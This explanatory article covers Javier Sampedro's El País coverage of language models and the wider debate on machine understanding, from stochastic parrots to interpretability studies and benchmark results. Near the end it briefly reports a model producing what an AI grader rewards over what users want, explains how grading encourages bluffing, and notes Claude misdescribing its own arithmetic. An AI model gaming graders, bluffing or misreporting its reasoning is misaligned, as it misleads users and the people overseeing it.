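# Javier Sampedro's El País columns on whether language models understand or think

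## Javier Sampedro and the claim that language models only imitate language

Javier Sampedro Pleite (Madrid, 1960) is a Spanish science journalist and El País columnist who was previously a molecular biologist. Cortiñas Rovira, who interviewed him 25 times for a doctoral thesis on his journalism, writes in *La globalización del periodismo científico bajo patrones anglosajones* (2007) that Sampedro took a biology degree at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid in 1983 and a doctorate in 1988. He then worked under the biologist Ginés Morata in Madrid and, from 1991 to 1993, at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. In 1991 he published a paper in Nature on a fruit-fly gene. He told Gras Pino, in *la ciència no es pot entendre si no es divulga*, that ten years shut up in laboratories was a long time and that he lacked the stubbornness research demands. He took El País's master's course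 in journalism and joined the paper in 1995, starting on the economics pages.

Sampedro's main subject in the years Cortiñas Rovira studied (1998 to 2003) was genetics, followed by evolution, then the brain and language. His books from the 2000s are not chiefly about minds. *Deconstruyendo a Darwin* (2002) reviews Darwinism in the light of genetics, *¿Con qué sueñan las moscas?* (2004) collects 62 short newspaper pieces, and *El siglo de la ciencia* (Ediciones Península, 2009) is a history of twentieth-century science. He named the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Daniel Dennett among his influences, and both treat the mind as a kind of computation. But he praised Pinker for his humour and Dennett for making confusing things clear, so this is weak evidence about his own view of minds. More important for reading his columns, the narrator is not always Sampedro himself. He has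 published a short story about a genetically selected man in the news pages, and a science column that copies a Borges story almost line by line.

### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Gómez-Rodríguez, in *Grandes modelos de lenguaje*, gives the Spanish fragment "se me ha roto el" (roughly, "my … has broken") as an example. The model computes a probability for every token it knows. With invented numbers, and whole words for simplicity, the list might run:

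- *móvil* (phone): 0.50
- *jarrón* (vase): 0.20
- *corazón* (heart): 0.10
- all other words together: 0.20

The program then draws a word at random, with these numbers as the odds. Suppose *corazón* comes up. The program adds it to the fragment, feeds the longer fragment back in and computes a new list, in which "when" now stands higher than it did before. A whole essay comes out of this loop. Earlier text shifts the odds too: after a paragraph about a divorce, *corazón* would have started well above 0.10. In symbols, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

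P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The crudest way to get such probabilities is to count. Gómez-Rodríguez looked up "unidos de" in a Spanish collection of a million words and found it thirteen times. "Norteamérica" followed seven times, "América" five times and "trabajar" once, which gives probabilities of about 0.54, 0.38 and 0.08. Counting fails for longer fragments because almost any run of ten words is new. A neural network calculates the probabilities instead. In *Grandes modelos de lenguaje (LLM)*, Lee and Trott explain how GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, does this. Each word becomes a list of numbers, 12,288 of them in the largest version, and the lists pass through 96 layers of calculation. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between words. In a sentence about someone looking for change, this is how the numbers for *banco*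 come to represent a financial bank rather than a river bank.

Training sets the network's adjustable numbers. The network gets a piece of real text and assigns a probability to the token that came next. If that token was *jarrón* and the network gave it a probability of 0.20, the error is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. A small adjustment that raises the probability to 0.25 cuts the error to about 1.39. The training program makes such adjustments over billions of tokens. Developers of chat systems then train them further on model answers and human ratings. "Reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before answering, are also trained on whether the final answer was right. The argument that follows concerns systems trained only to predict the next token.

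### The stochastic parrot argument

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about the energy that large models consume and the prejudices they absorb from the web. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, without reference to meaning. The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that the image was a warning against being fooled by fluent text. Most of the reasoning behind it appeared a year earlier in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), where Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained on text alone cannot learn what the text means. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute began with a blog post and a long Twitter thread in 2018.

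The argument starts from the training task. Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, whatever its size or design. Bender and colleagues therefore group older models that count word sequences with newer neural networks. In their view, the two differ in how much data they use and how widely people use them.

Critics answer that training a network to predict text doesn't determine how it makes its predictions. Take a text that reads "the sum of 4,817 and 2,356 is". A network could store the answers for all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, but learning to add would get them all right with far less storage. Stories may likewise be easier to predict if the network keeps track of where a character is and what she wants, and Lee and Trott describe language models that seem to keep track of such things. So good prediction may require a model of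 whatever the text describes. Shallow tricks also reduce prediction error, however, and experiments are needed to find out which a given network has learned. Still, Bender and colleagues rule out a model of the world too quickly. They write that generated text rests on no intent to communicate and no model of the world, because training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The lack of a listener is a reason to doubt the intent, but hardly the model of the world, since a system might build one without ever having had a listener.

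The next premise is that the training data contain only form, not what the language is about. Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth or hands.

One objection is that people wrote the text while living in the world, so the pattern of their words reflects much of the world's pattern. Google's word2vec, a 2013 system that learned only which words appear in similar sentences in news articles, could complete the analogy "Paris is to France as Berlin is to Germany." Bender and Koller know of these results but call similarity between words a weak reflection of meaning. A system may place "coconut" near "mango" and still be unable to pick out a coconut from a pile of fruit.

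Bender and Koller make an important concession about another example. They say a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, could not learn to execute a program. Colleagues pointed out that public code is full of unit tests, short checks that state which output belongs to which input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get at the meaning of Java from these tests, provided its developer had equipped it to recognise them. They give no argument for that condition. If a network can learn to recognise unit tests by itself, then some text supplies part of its own grounding, the connection between words and what they are about. Recipes, captions and exam papers with answers are equivalents in ordinary prose.

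They also point out that children need more than exposure to speech. English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from brief play with a Mandarin speaker but not from Mandarin television. These studies are good evidence about infants, but they cannot show whether a machine that reads more text than any person could in a lifetime needs the same help.

Bender and Koller's argument depends on their definition of meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate, such as the wish that somebody open the window. Understanding means getting from e to i. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same whoever uses it. Bender and Koller argue that a learner who sees only expressions has too little information to work out what those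 expressions are paired with.

Functionalists, who define mental abilities by what they enable a system to do, say that understanding is the ability to use information correctly in new situations, whether or not any experience accompanies it. In this sense, a system understands if it responds to "it's freezing in here" by offering to shut the window, and responds equally well to thousands of other sentences it has never encountered. This differs surprisingly little from Bender and Koller's definition, which does not mention experience either. A machine that reliably got from e to i would satisfy both definitions. The disagreement is over whether a machine trained on form could do so reliably, and the octopus thought experiment is meant to show that it could not.

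Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus, which knows no English, taps the cable. It studies the patterns until it can predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. A is satisfied because A supplies the reply's meaning. But when a bear attacks and A begs for a way to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

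Bender and Koller tried a version of the bear message on GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" That failure was a poor guide to later systems. Current chatbots give usable advice about bears and can work out what a short Java program will print. A defender can fairly say that the argument doesn't cover these chatbots, because Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training goes beyond form, and chatbots are also trained on images, human ratings and the results of running code. But then the argument no longer applies to the chatbots people use. The octopus also had much less to learn from than a language model does. It had read only two people's chat, while a language model is trained on text that includes survival manuals, and many people who have never met a bear could help A from what they have read. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity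 of text is irrelevant, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many responses. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding, which the example of addition puts in doubt.

The last premise explains why the output would seem meaningful even if it were not. Bender and colleagues hold that readers supply the coherence, because we interpret every text by guessing at its author's beliefs and aims, even when it has no author. This is surely right about small talk, but it explains much less about computer code. A compiler (the program that turns written code into something a machine can run) works without guessing at anyone's aims, so whether code runs and gives the right result does not depend on a generous reader.

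The phrase spread quickly in Spanish. The linguist José Luis Mendívil introduced general readers to Bender's *loros estocásticos* in Letras Libres (2023), and Telos' *ChatGPT en el país de los lingüistas* called language models stochastic parrots "por ahora", for now. That qualifier limits the claim to the current state of the technology, whereas Bender and Koller argued in principle that no amount of text would ever be enough.

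### Where the Chinese room differs

Writers often conflate the parrot metaphor with an older thought experiment, the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a set of books. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle says neither the person nor anything else in it does.

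Searle grants from the start that the answers are perfect, while Bender and Koller say that the octopus will eventually be caught out. A chatbot that keeps improving is therefore evidence against the octopus argument but not against Searle's. Bender and Koller also allow that a system could learn some meaning if its data linked words to pictures or to successful conversations. That would not satisfy Searle, who rejects the idea that running a program, on any data, could be enough for understanding.

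The best-known reply to Searle is that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of person, books and rules understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the books and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply reject this because they think the memorised rules would form a second system inside the same head. Observing behaviour could not show which side is right.

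### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The question "Does it understand?" often combines several questions. Understanding, in the functional sense, means using information correctly in new cases. Reasoning is narrower and means getting from premises to a conclusion by steps that support it. A program that proves theorems in logic reasons in this sense, but hardly anyone thinks it understands a newspaper. Meaning concerns whether the words a model produces are about anything. Bender and Koller's two relations are useful here, because "the window is open" has its conventional meaning in English whatever produced it, even if no one intended to tell anyone anything. Consciousness concerns whether the system has any experience, and a person could grant a machine the other three and still deny it this one.

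Commentators do treat these questions as separate. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in Letras Libres (2023), denied both that language models reason and that they understand. Gómez-Rodríguez lists whether the models understand language and whether they could become conscious as separate open questions. Mendívil reports a similar-sounding dispute over what the models can teach us about people. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi holds that language models are real theories of language, while Noam Chomsky and two co-authors reject them as irrelevant to the human language faculty, however useful they may be as engineering. Resolving that dispute would not settle whether the models understand, since a model could understand a great deal in a way that no human brain does.

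Newspaper writing seldom makes these distinctions clear. A columnist who writes that a chatbot "doesn't think" may mean that it doesn't reason or that it doesn't experience anything. One who writes that it "understands" the reader's question may mean only that it gave a good answer.

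## What his El País columns say, from late 2022 to 2026

A search for Sampedro's columns on language models, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 2026, found only two sentences, both from one article and quoted by another writer. Sampedro may well have written more, since the search reached no El País pages and barely covered 2026.

The article is "Inteligencia artificial: el miedo no es un argumento" ("Artificial intelligence: fear is not an argument"), dated 5 January 2024. It may not be a column, since its web address places it under Proyecto Tendencias ("trends project") rather than opinion. The two sentences appear in *Luces, sombras y riesgos de la inteligencia artificial* (Álvarez Cantalapiedra, 2024), which introduces an issue of Papeles, a Spanish journal on social and ecological questions.

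Sampedro explains in the columns how a neural network is built. Each artificial neuron takes many inputs from the layer below and sends one output to the layer above. He compares this with a natural neuron, which has many dendrites (the branches that receive signals) and a single axon (the fibre that sends them on). He adds that the information becomes more abstract with each layer, as it does in our visual cortex.

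An artificial neuron multiplies each input by an adjustable number, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. With inputs of 2 and 3 and adjustable numbers of 0.5 and −1, the total is 1 − 3 = −2. A common rule turns negative totals into zero, so this neuron would send 0 to the next layer. In a network that recognises photographs, neurons in the early layers typically respond to edges and those in later layers to whole objects. Sampedro has roughly this progression in mind when he mentions the visual cortex. The comparison fits language models less closely, because it leaves out the attention step.

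None of this commits him to a view on whether language models understand. A network that reads handwritten postcodes also has layers of artificial neurons, and hardly anyone would say that it understands an address. Somebody who accepts the comparison can also accept the stochastic parrot argument, which does not depend on a system's design. Álvarez Cantalapiedra presents both views, using Sampedro's sentences to explain the technology and then quoting Xavier Casanovas, who teaches ethics at Ramon Llull University, as saying that AI does not understand what it says. The two quotations are a page apart, but the denial is Casanovas's, not Sampedro's.

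The title is a little more informative about Sampedro's attitude. It suggests that he was arguing against people who reject AI out of fear, though newspaper editors often write the titles. But whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether it understands. A program with no understanding could still flood an election with fake videos. Álvarez Cantalapiedra's own essay is mostly about the risks of AI, so he probably chose the two sentences because they explain the technology clearly. They may not reflect what the rest of Sampedro's article argues.

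It remains unknown whether Sampedro thinks language models understand, reason or mean anything by what they write, and whether he would judge this by their behaviour, their mechanism or whether they have experiences. The quoted sentences only explain a mechanism. They contain no mention of stochastic parrots and no evidence of whether he has endorsed, qualified or rejected that description elsewhere. Showing that he changed his mind would take two dated texts with different answers to the same question, and the quoted sentences contain no answer.

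### ChatGPT in the Spanish press

Two academic studies describe what El País and other Spanish newspapers published about ChatGPT in its first year. Both samples end before January 2024, so neither includes Sampedro's article.

González-Arias and López-García (2023), in *ChatGPT*, collected 176 open-access articles containing the word "ChatGPT" from the 100 days after its launch. Of these, 47 came from El País, 52 from La Voz de Galicia, 44 from elDiario.es, 21 from El Mundo and 12 from infoLibre. The researchers picked out 530 statements of opinion and sorted them by topic and speaker. The prevailing opinion was that ChatGPT was an extraordinary technological milestone, although its mistakes showed that the technology was immature. The main complaints were that it could not tell true from false, worked as a black box and did not account for its sources. Commentators also saw a commercial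 war over AI and wanted regulation to limit malicious use.

These complaints are mostly about whether people can rely on ChatGPT. The first comes closest to the question of understanding, but it is still different, because a person can understand the sentence "the bridge is open" without knowing whether it is true. Being unable to see how a system reaches its answers also does not show that the system lacks understanding.

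The study is of little use for finding out what a particular columnist thought. González-Arias and López-García warn that their method obscures individual opinions. They also count a writer's views together with those of the people quoted, and they don't distinguish news from opinion pieces. To give the newspapers equal weight, they took only the first 106 statements from each, because infoLibre's 12 articles contained only 106. If El País's articles contained opinions at the same rate, its 47 articles would have held about 415, and the analysis would have covered only a quarter of them. A column could therefore be in the collection without contributing to the results.

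Ortega Garrido (2024), in a chapter of *IA, educación y medios de comunicación*, studied 40 texts, all from El País, published from November 2022 to November 2023: 30 news stories, six opinion articles, three interviews and an editorial. He used software to find words that were unusually frequent in them compared with a very large collection of Spanish from the web. Security was the most prominent topic, followed by the effect of ChatGPT on jobs, and he concludes that the texts stressed problems and threats more than benefits. He found little that was distinctive in the opinion articles when he looked at them separately.

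The conclusion about threats is plausible, but the word counts are weak evidence for it. The software gives higher scores to words that are rare elsewhere, so "deepfakes", which appears six times, scores more than twice as high as "algoritmo", which appears 31 times. His list of revealing phrases includes "amenaza existencial" (existential threat), which appears only twice in some 40,000 words, and both uses could come from the same article.

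Ortega Garrido's sample also looks less complete than he says. He describes it as practically everything El País published about ChatGPT that year, yet González-Arias and López-García found 47 El País articles in the first 100 days alone. Some of those may have mentioned ChatGPT only in passing, which would explain part of the gap. But all five El País texts he cites by date appeared between 21 and 25 November 2023, so the sample may lean heavily on a single week.

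Two of those five describe a quarrel between people who expect catastrophe from AI and people who expect utopia. Sampedro's title, six weeks later, would fit easily into that quarrel. Ortega Garrido's list of words typical of the coverage includes "catastrofista", "apocalíptico" and "utópico", but nothing about parrots or understanding. The lack of words about understanding is little guide to how often El País discussed it, because everyday verbs such as *entender* (to understand) and *pensar* (to think) are too common in all Spanish writing to stand out in such a comparison. *Estocástico* is much rarer, so a few uses might well have given it a high score. But Ortega Garrido prints only some of the high-scoring words, so its absence is weak evidence that El País's writers were not using the phrase.

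## What experiments show about understanding in language models

Bender and Koller relied mostly on thought experiments, but researchers can test parts of their argument directly. They can check whether the numbers inside a network represent the things its training text describes, or give it problems whose answers nobody has written down. Several results that first seemed to be evidence against understanding in language models look different a year or two later.

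### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. A player who places a disc flips every enemy disc in a line between it and another of the player's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues chose Othello because it has simple rules but far too many possible games to memorise. They trained a small GPT-type network to predict the next legal move from the moves so far. Its 60 tokens were the names of the squares where a player can move, and its training data contained no description of the board or the rules.

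A list of Othello moves leaves out which discs each move flips. At the start, white has discs on D4 and E5, and black has discs on D5 and E4. If black opens with D3, the white disc on D4 turns black because it now lies between D3 and D5. The network receives only the token "D3", so it needs some way to track the color of the disc on D4 to predict legal moves later.

After the network had trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a second small network that guesses from the first one's internal numbers whether each square is empty, black or white. The probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. On an untrained network it got 26.2% wrong, so the probe was not simply working out the board by itself. When Li and colleagues changed the internal numbers mid-game to represent a different board, the network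 began predicting moves that were legal on that board. This is the most important result because it indicates that the network uses its information about the board, which the probe's accuracy alone could not show.

Nanda and colleagues studied the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that a much simpler probe could read the board if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by colour. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game. They report up to 99% accuracy in linking the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

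Bender and colleagues inferred from the training task that a language model has no model of the world, and the Othello network is a counterexample to that inference. It was trained on form alone, without pictures, human ratings or feedback from play. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because every token names a square and every game in the training data obeys the rules. Ordinary text is full of errors and omissions, and the word "coconut" does not correspond to a coconut as neatly as a token does to a square. The experiment shows that prediction can produce a model of what the text describes, but not how often this happens for everyday subjects.

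### Four hundred people and seven models

The Universidad Autónoma de Barcelona's *Tu asistente virtual favorito te responde, ¿pero realmente te entiende?* (2025) presented Spanish readers with a less favourable result from a comparison of 400 people with seven language models. The researchers asked simple questions, such as whether Mary deceived Lucy if John deceived Mary and Lucy deceived Mary. People did well, while the models varied a good deal and did worse as a group. The researchers also asked whether anyone had read Franck, given that Franck reads himself and that John reads himself, Anthony and Franck. Some models replied that they would need more information, such as what John was reading, a kind of mistake that no person made.

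This is the sort of error one would expect if the parrot argument were right. Reading usually involves books, and the models seem to have followed that pattern instead of the odd sentence they were given. Evelina Leivada, the study's lead author, draws the much stronger conclusion that intelligence, reasoning and grounding cannot emerge from statistical inference, but mistakes by seven models can't establish that. Some of the seven did better than others, which suggests that the failures depend at least partly on the particular model. The study appeared in 2024, and several generations of models have come out since.

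One of its authors, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, has since written in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that this newer OpenAI model explicitly builds symbolic models of the world while solving unfamiliar puzzle games. He had argued for years that AI needed such models but lacked them, and he finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that a leading company's product now uses them. He adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

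### Intermediate steps inside Claude

The Othello network was tiny. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic looked for similar structure in one of the company's commercial chatbot models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthened which others.

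When researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and strengthened those for Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If Claude had merely memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin", the swap should not have produced the capital of California, so the model was reasoning, if only in two steps.

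In another test, Claude was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* contrasted this finding with the view that language models are just sophisticated autocomplete. Claude produces one token at a time, but its choice of each token can depend on a word it has not yet written.

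Anthropic also found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The words "small" and *petit* have no letters in common, so a feature that responds to both is tracking more than spelling. Anthropic describes "a shared abstract space where meanings exist", which goes further than the evidence. Bender and Koller could reply that the two words appear in similar contexts in their respective languages, and that they had already conceded that such patterns weakly reflect meaning.

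The researchers said the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured just part of the computation. Their examples show that Claude sometimes works through intermediate steps, but not how often.

### Puzzles on which accuracy fell to zero

A few months later, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, reported results that seemed to show the opposite. The researchers compared reasoning models with standard counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, on puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The standard models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy versions of the puzzles but did worse on medium ones,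 and both kinds scored zero on the hardest.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, replies that the tests failed to "distinguish reasoning from typing". The models had to write out every move, and a Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes at least 2^15 − 1, or 32,767, moves. At ten tokens a move, that is about 330,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models were marked as failing them.

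The objection about impossible puzzles invalidates the results for those puzzles, but the length limit explains less. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at the same rate, which fits easily within the limit. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although they had room for more, and that giving them the solution method hardly helped.

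Small slips may account for much of the rest. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, whatever came before. Its chance of completing the whole puzzle is then 0.999 multiplied by itself once for every move:

- 7 discs (127 moves): 0.88
- 10 discs (1,023 moves): 0.36
- 15 discs (32,767 moves): less than one in a trillion

So the score can fall almost to zero while the ability to choose a move stays the same. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 32,767 moves. But a short computer program would not, and the models' failure to follow a method they were given is evidence that their reasoning in 2025 was unreliable over long sequences of steps.

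### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 2026, models contributed to arguments far longer than any of Apple's puzzles. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. This has consequences for how often prime numbers occur. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved a known lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy it.

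On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, it is 17 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) lists 175,187 modules, all of which compile, and finds that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

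A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so readers cannot be supplying the coherence here, as Bender and colleagues suggest they do with generated text. Claude could not have copied the answer, because nobody had published a proof. It also could not have found one by blind luck, because even with only two choices for each line, there would have been 2^17,000,000 possible texts. A checker also catches errors as they occur, so they need not accumulate as they did in the Tower of Hanoi.

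The proof is therefore very strong evidence that a system built around a language model can reason. It is weaker evidence about what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge worked with it. Williams also raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model might solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Some mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. After Alpöge's earlier work with Claude on the Jacobian conjecture, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago told Fortune (2026) that AI gives mathematicians the "how" without the "why". His complaint concerns what people can learn from the proofs, and it doesn't settle whether the model had grasped an idea that it failed to explain.

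### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of functional understanding, because it measures how a system copes with unfamiliar situations. ARC Prize released this set of puzzle games in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed on their first attempt. A model gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

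Scores rose quickly, as figures from Zeng and colleagues, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, show:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what information the model retains. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted setup preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an example from July in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in the adapted setup. No leading model had got past the first level of that game in the standard setup.

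The adapted setup seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their train of thought after every move. The standard setup is more useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and the gap of nearly 30 points suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra is still poor at deciding what to write down. Zeng and colleagues' results also suggest that low early scores understated what the models could do. The researchers had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games this way, with no change to the models. That score includes second attempts, since Fable 5 replayed games on which Opus scored below 80 and the researchers kept the better result.

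ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is hard to describe as stitching together familiar phrases. A system understands a game in the functional sense if it works out what an unexplained button does and uses that knowledge to reach a goal it had to infer.

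The same family of models does badly at some things that seem easier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wants. He adds that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user intended.

Grading can also encourage a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a grader awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of success then scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A model may bluff because its training rewarded bluffing, as a student who understands physics may bluff in a history exam. But using information correctly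 includes recognising when one lacks it, so habitual bluffing would count against a model's functional understanding of the subjects on which it guesses.

### Grounding and consciousness

Whether any of these systems has grounding depends on what kind of connection between words and things is enough. The Othello network links the token "D4" to a square on an internal board, and this link affects its predictions, but the network has never had contact with a physical board. The experiment doesn't show whether such a link is enough for grounding. The tokens are ungrounded if grounding requires perception or action, but grounded in a small way if it requires only a reliable correspondence.

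The later results don't settle the matter either, because their models learned from more than text. An ARC-AGI-3 player acts and observes the consequences, which is the kind of connection Bender and Koller say text lacks, so its success is compatible with their claim that form alone is not enough. The Riemann proof is even less help, since nobody can point to a zero of the zeta function as they can to a physical object.

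These experiments provide less evidence about consciousness than about understanding, because they measure what a system does or how its parts interact, not experience. Searle could accept every result and still deny that anything in the machine understands Chinese or mathematics. A functionalist about consciousness might take the results as some evidence of experience, but would also need a theory of which processes produce it.

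What a model says about itself is a poor guide to whether it feels anything, because even its account of a simple addition can be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude add 36 and 59, they found that one path in the network estimated the rough size of the answer and another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, Claude said it had carried the one, the method taught in schools.
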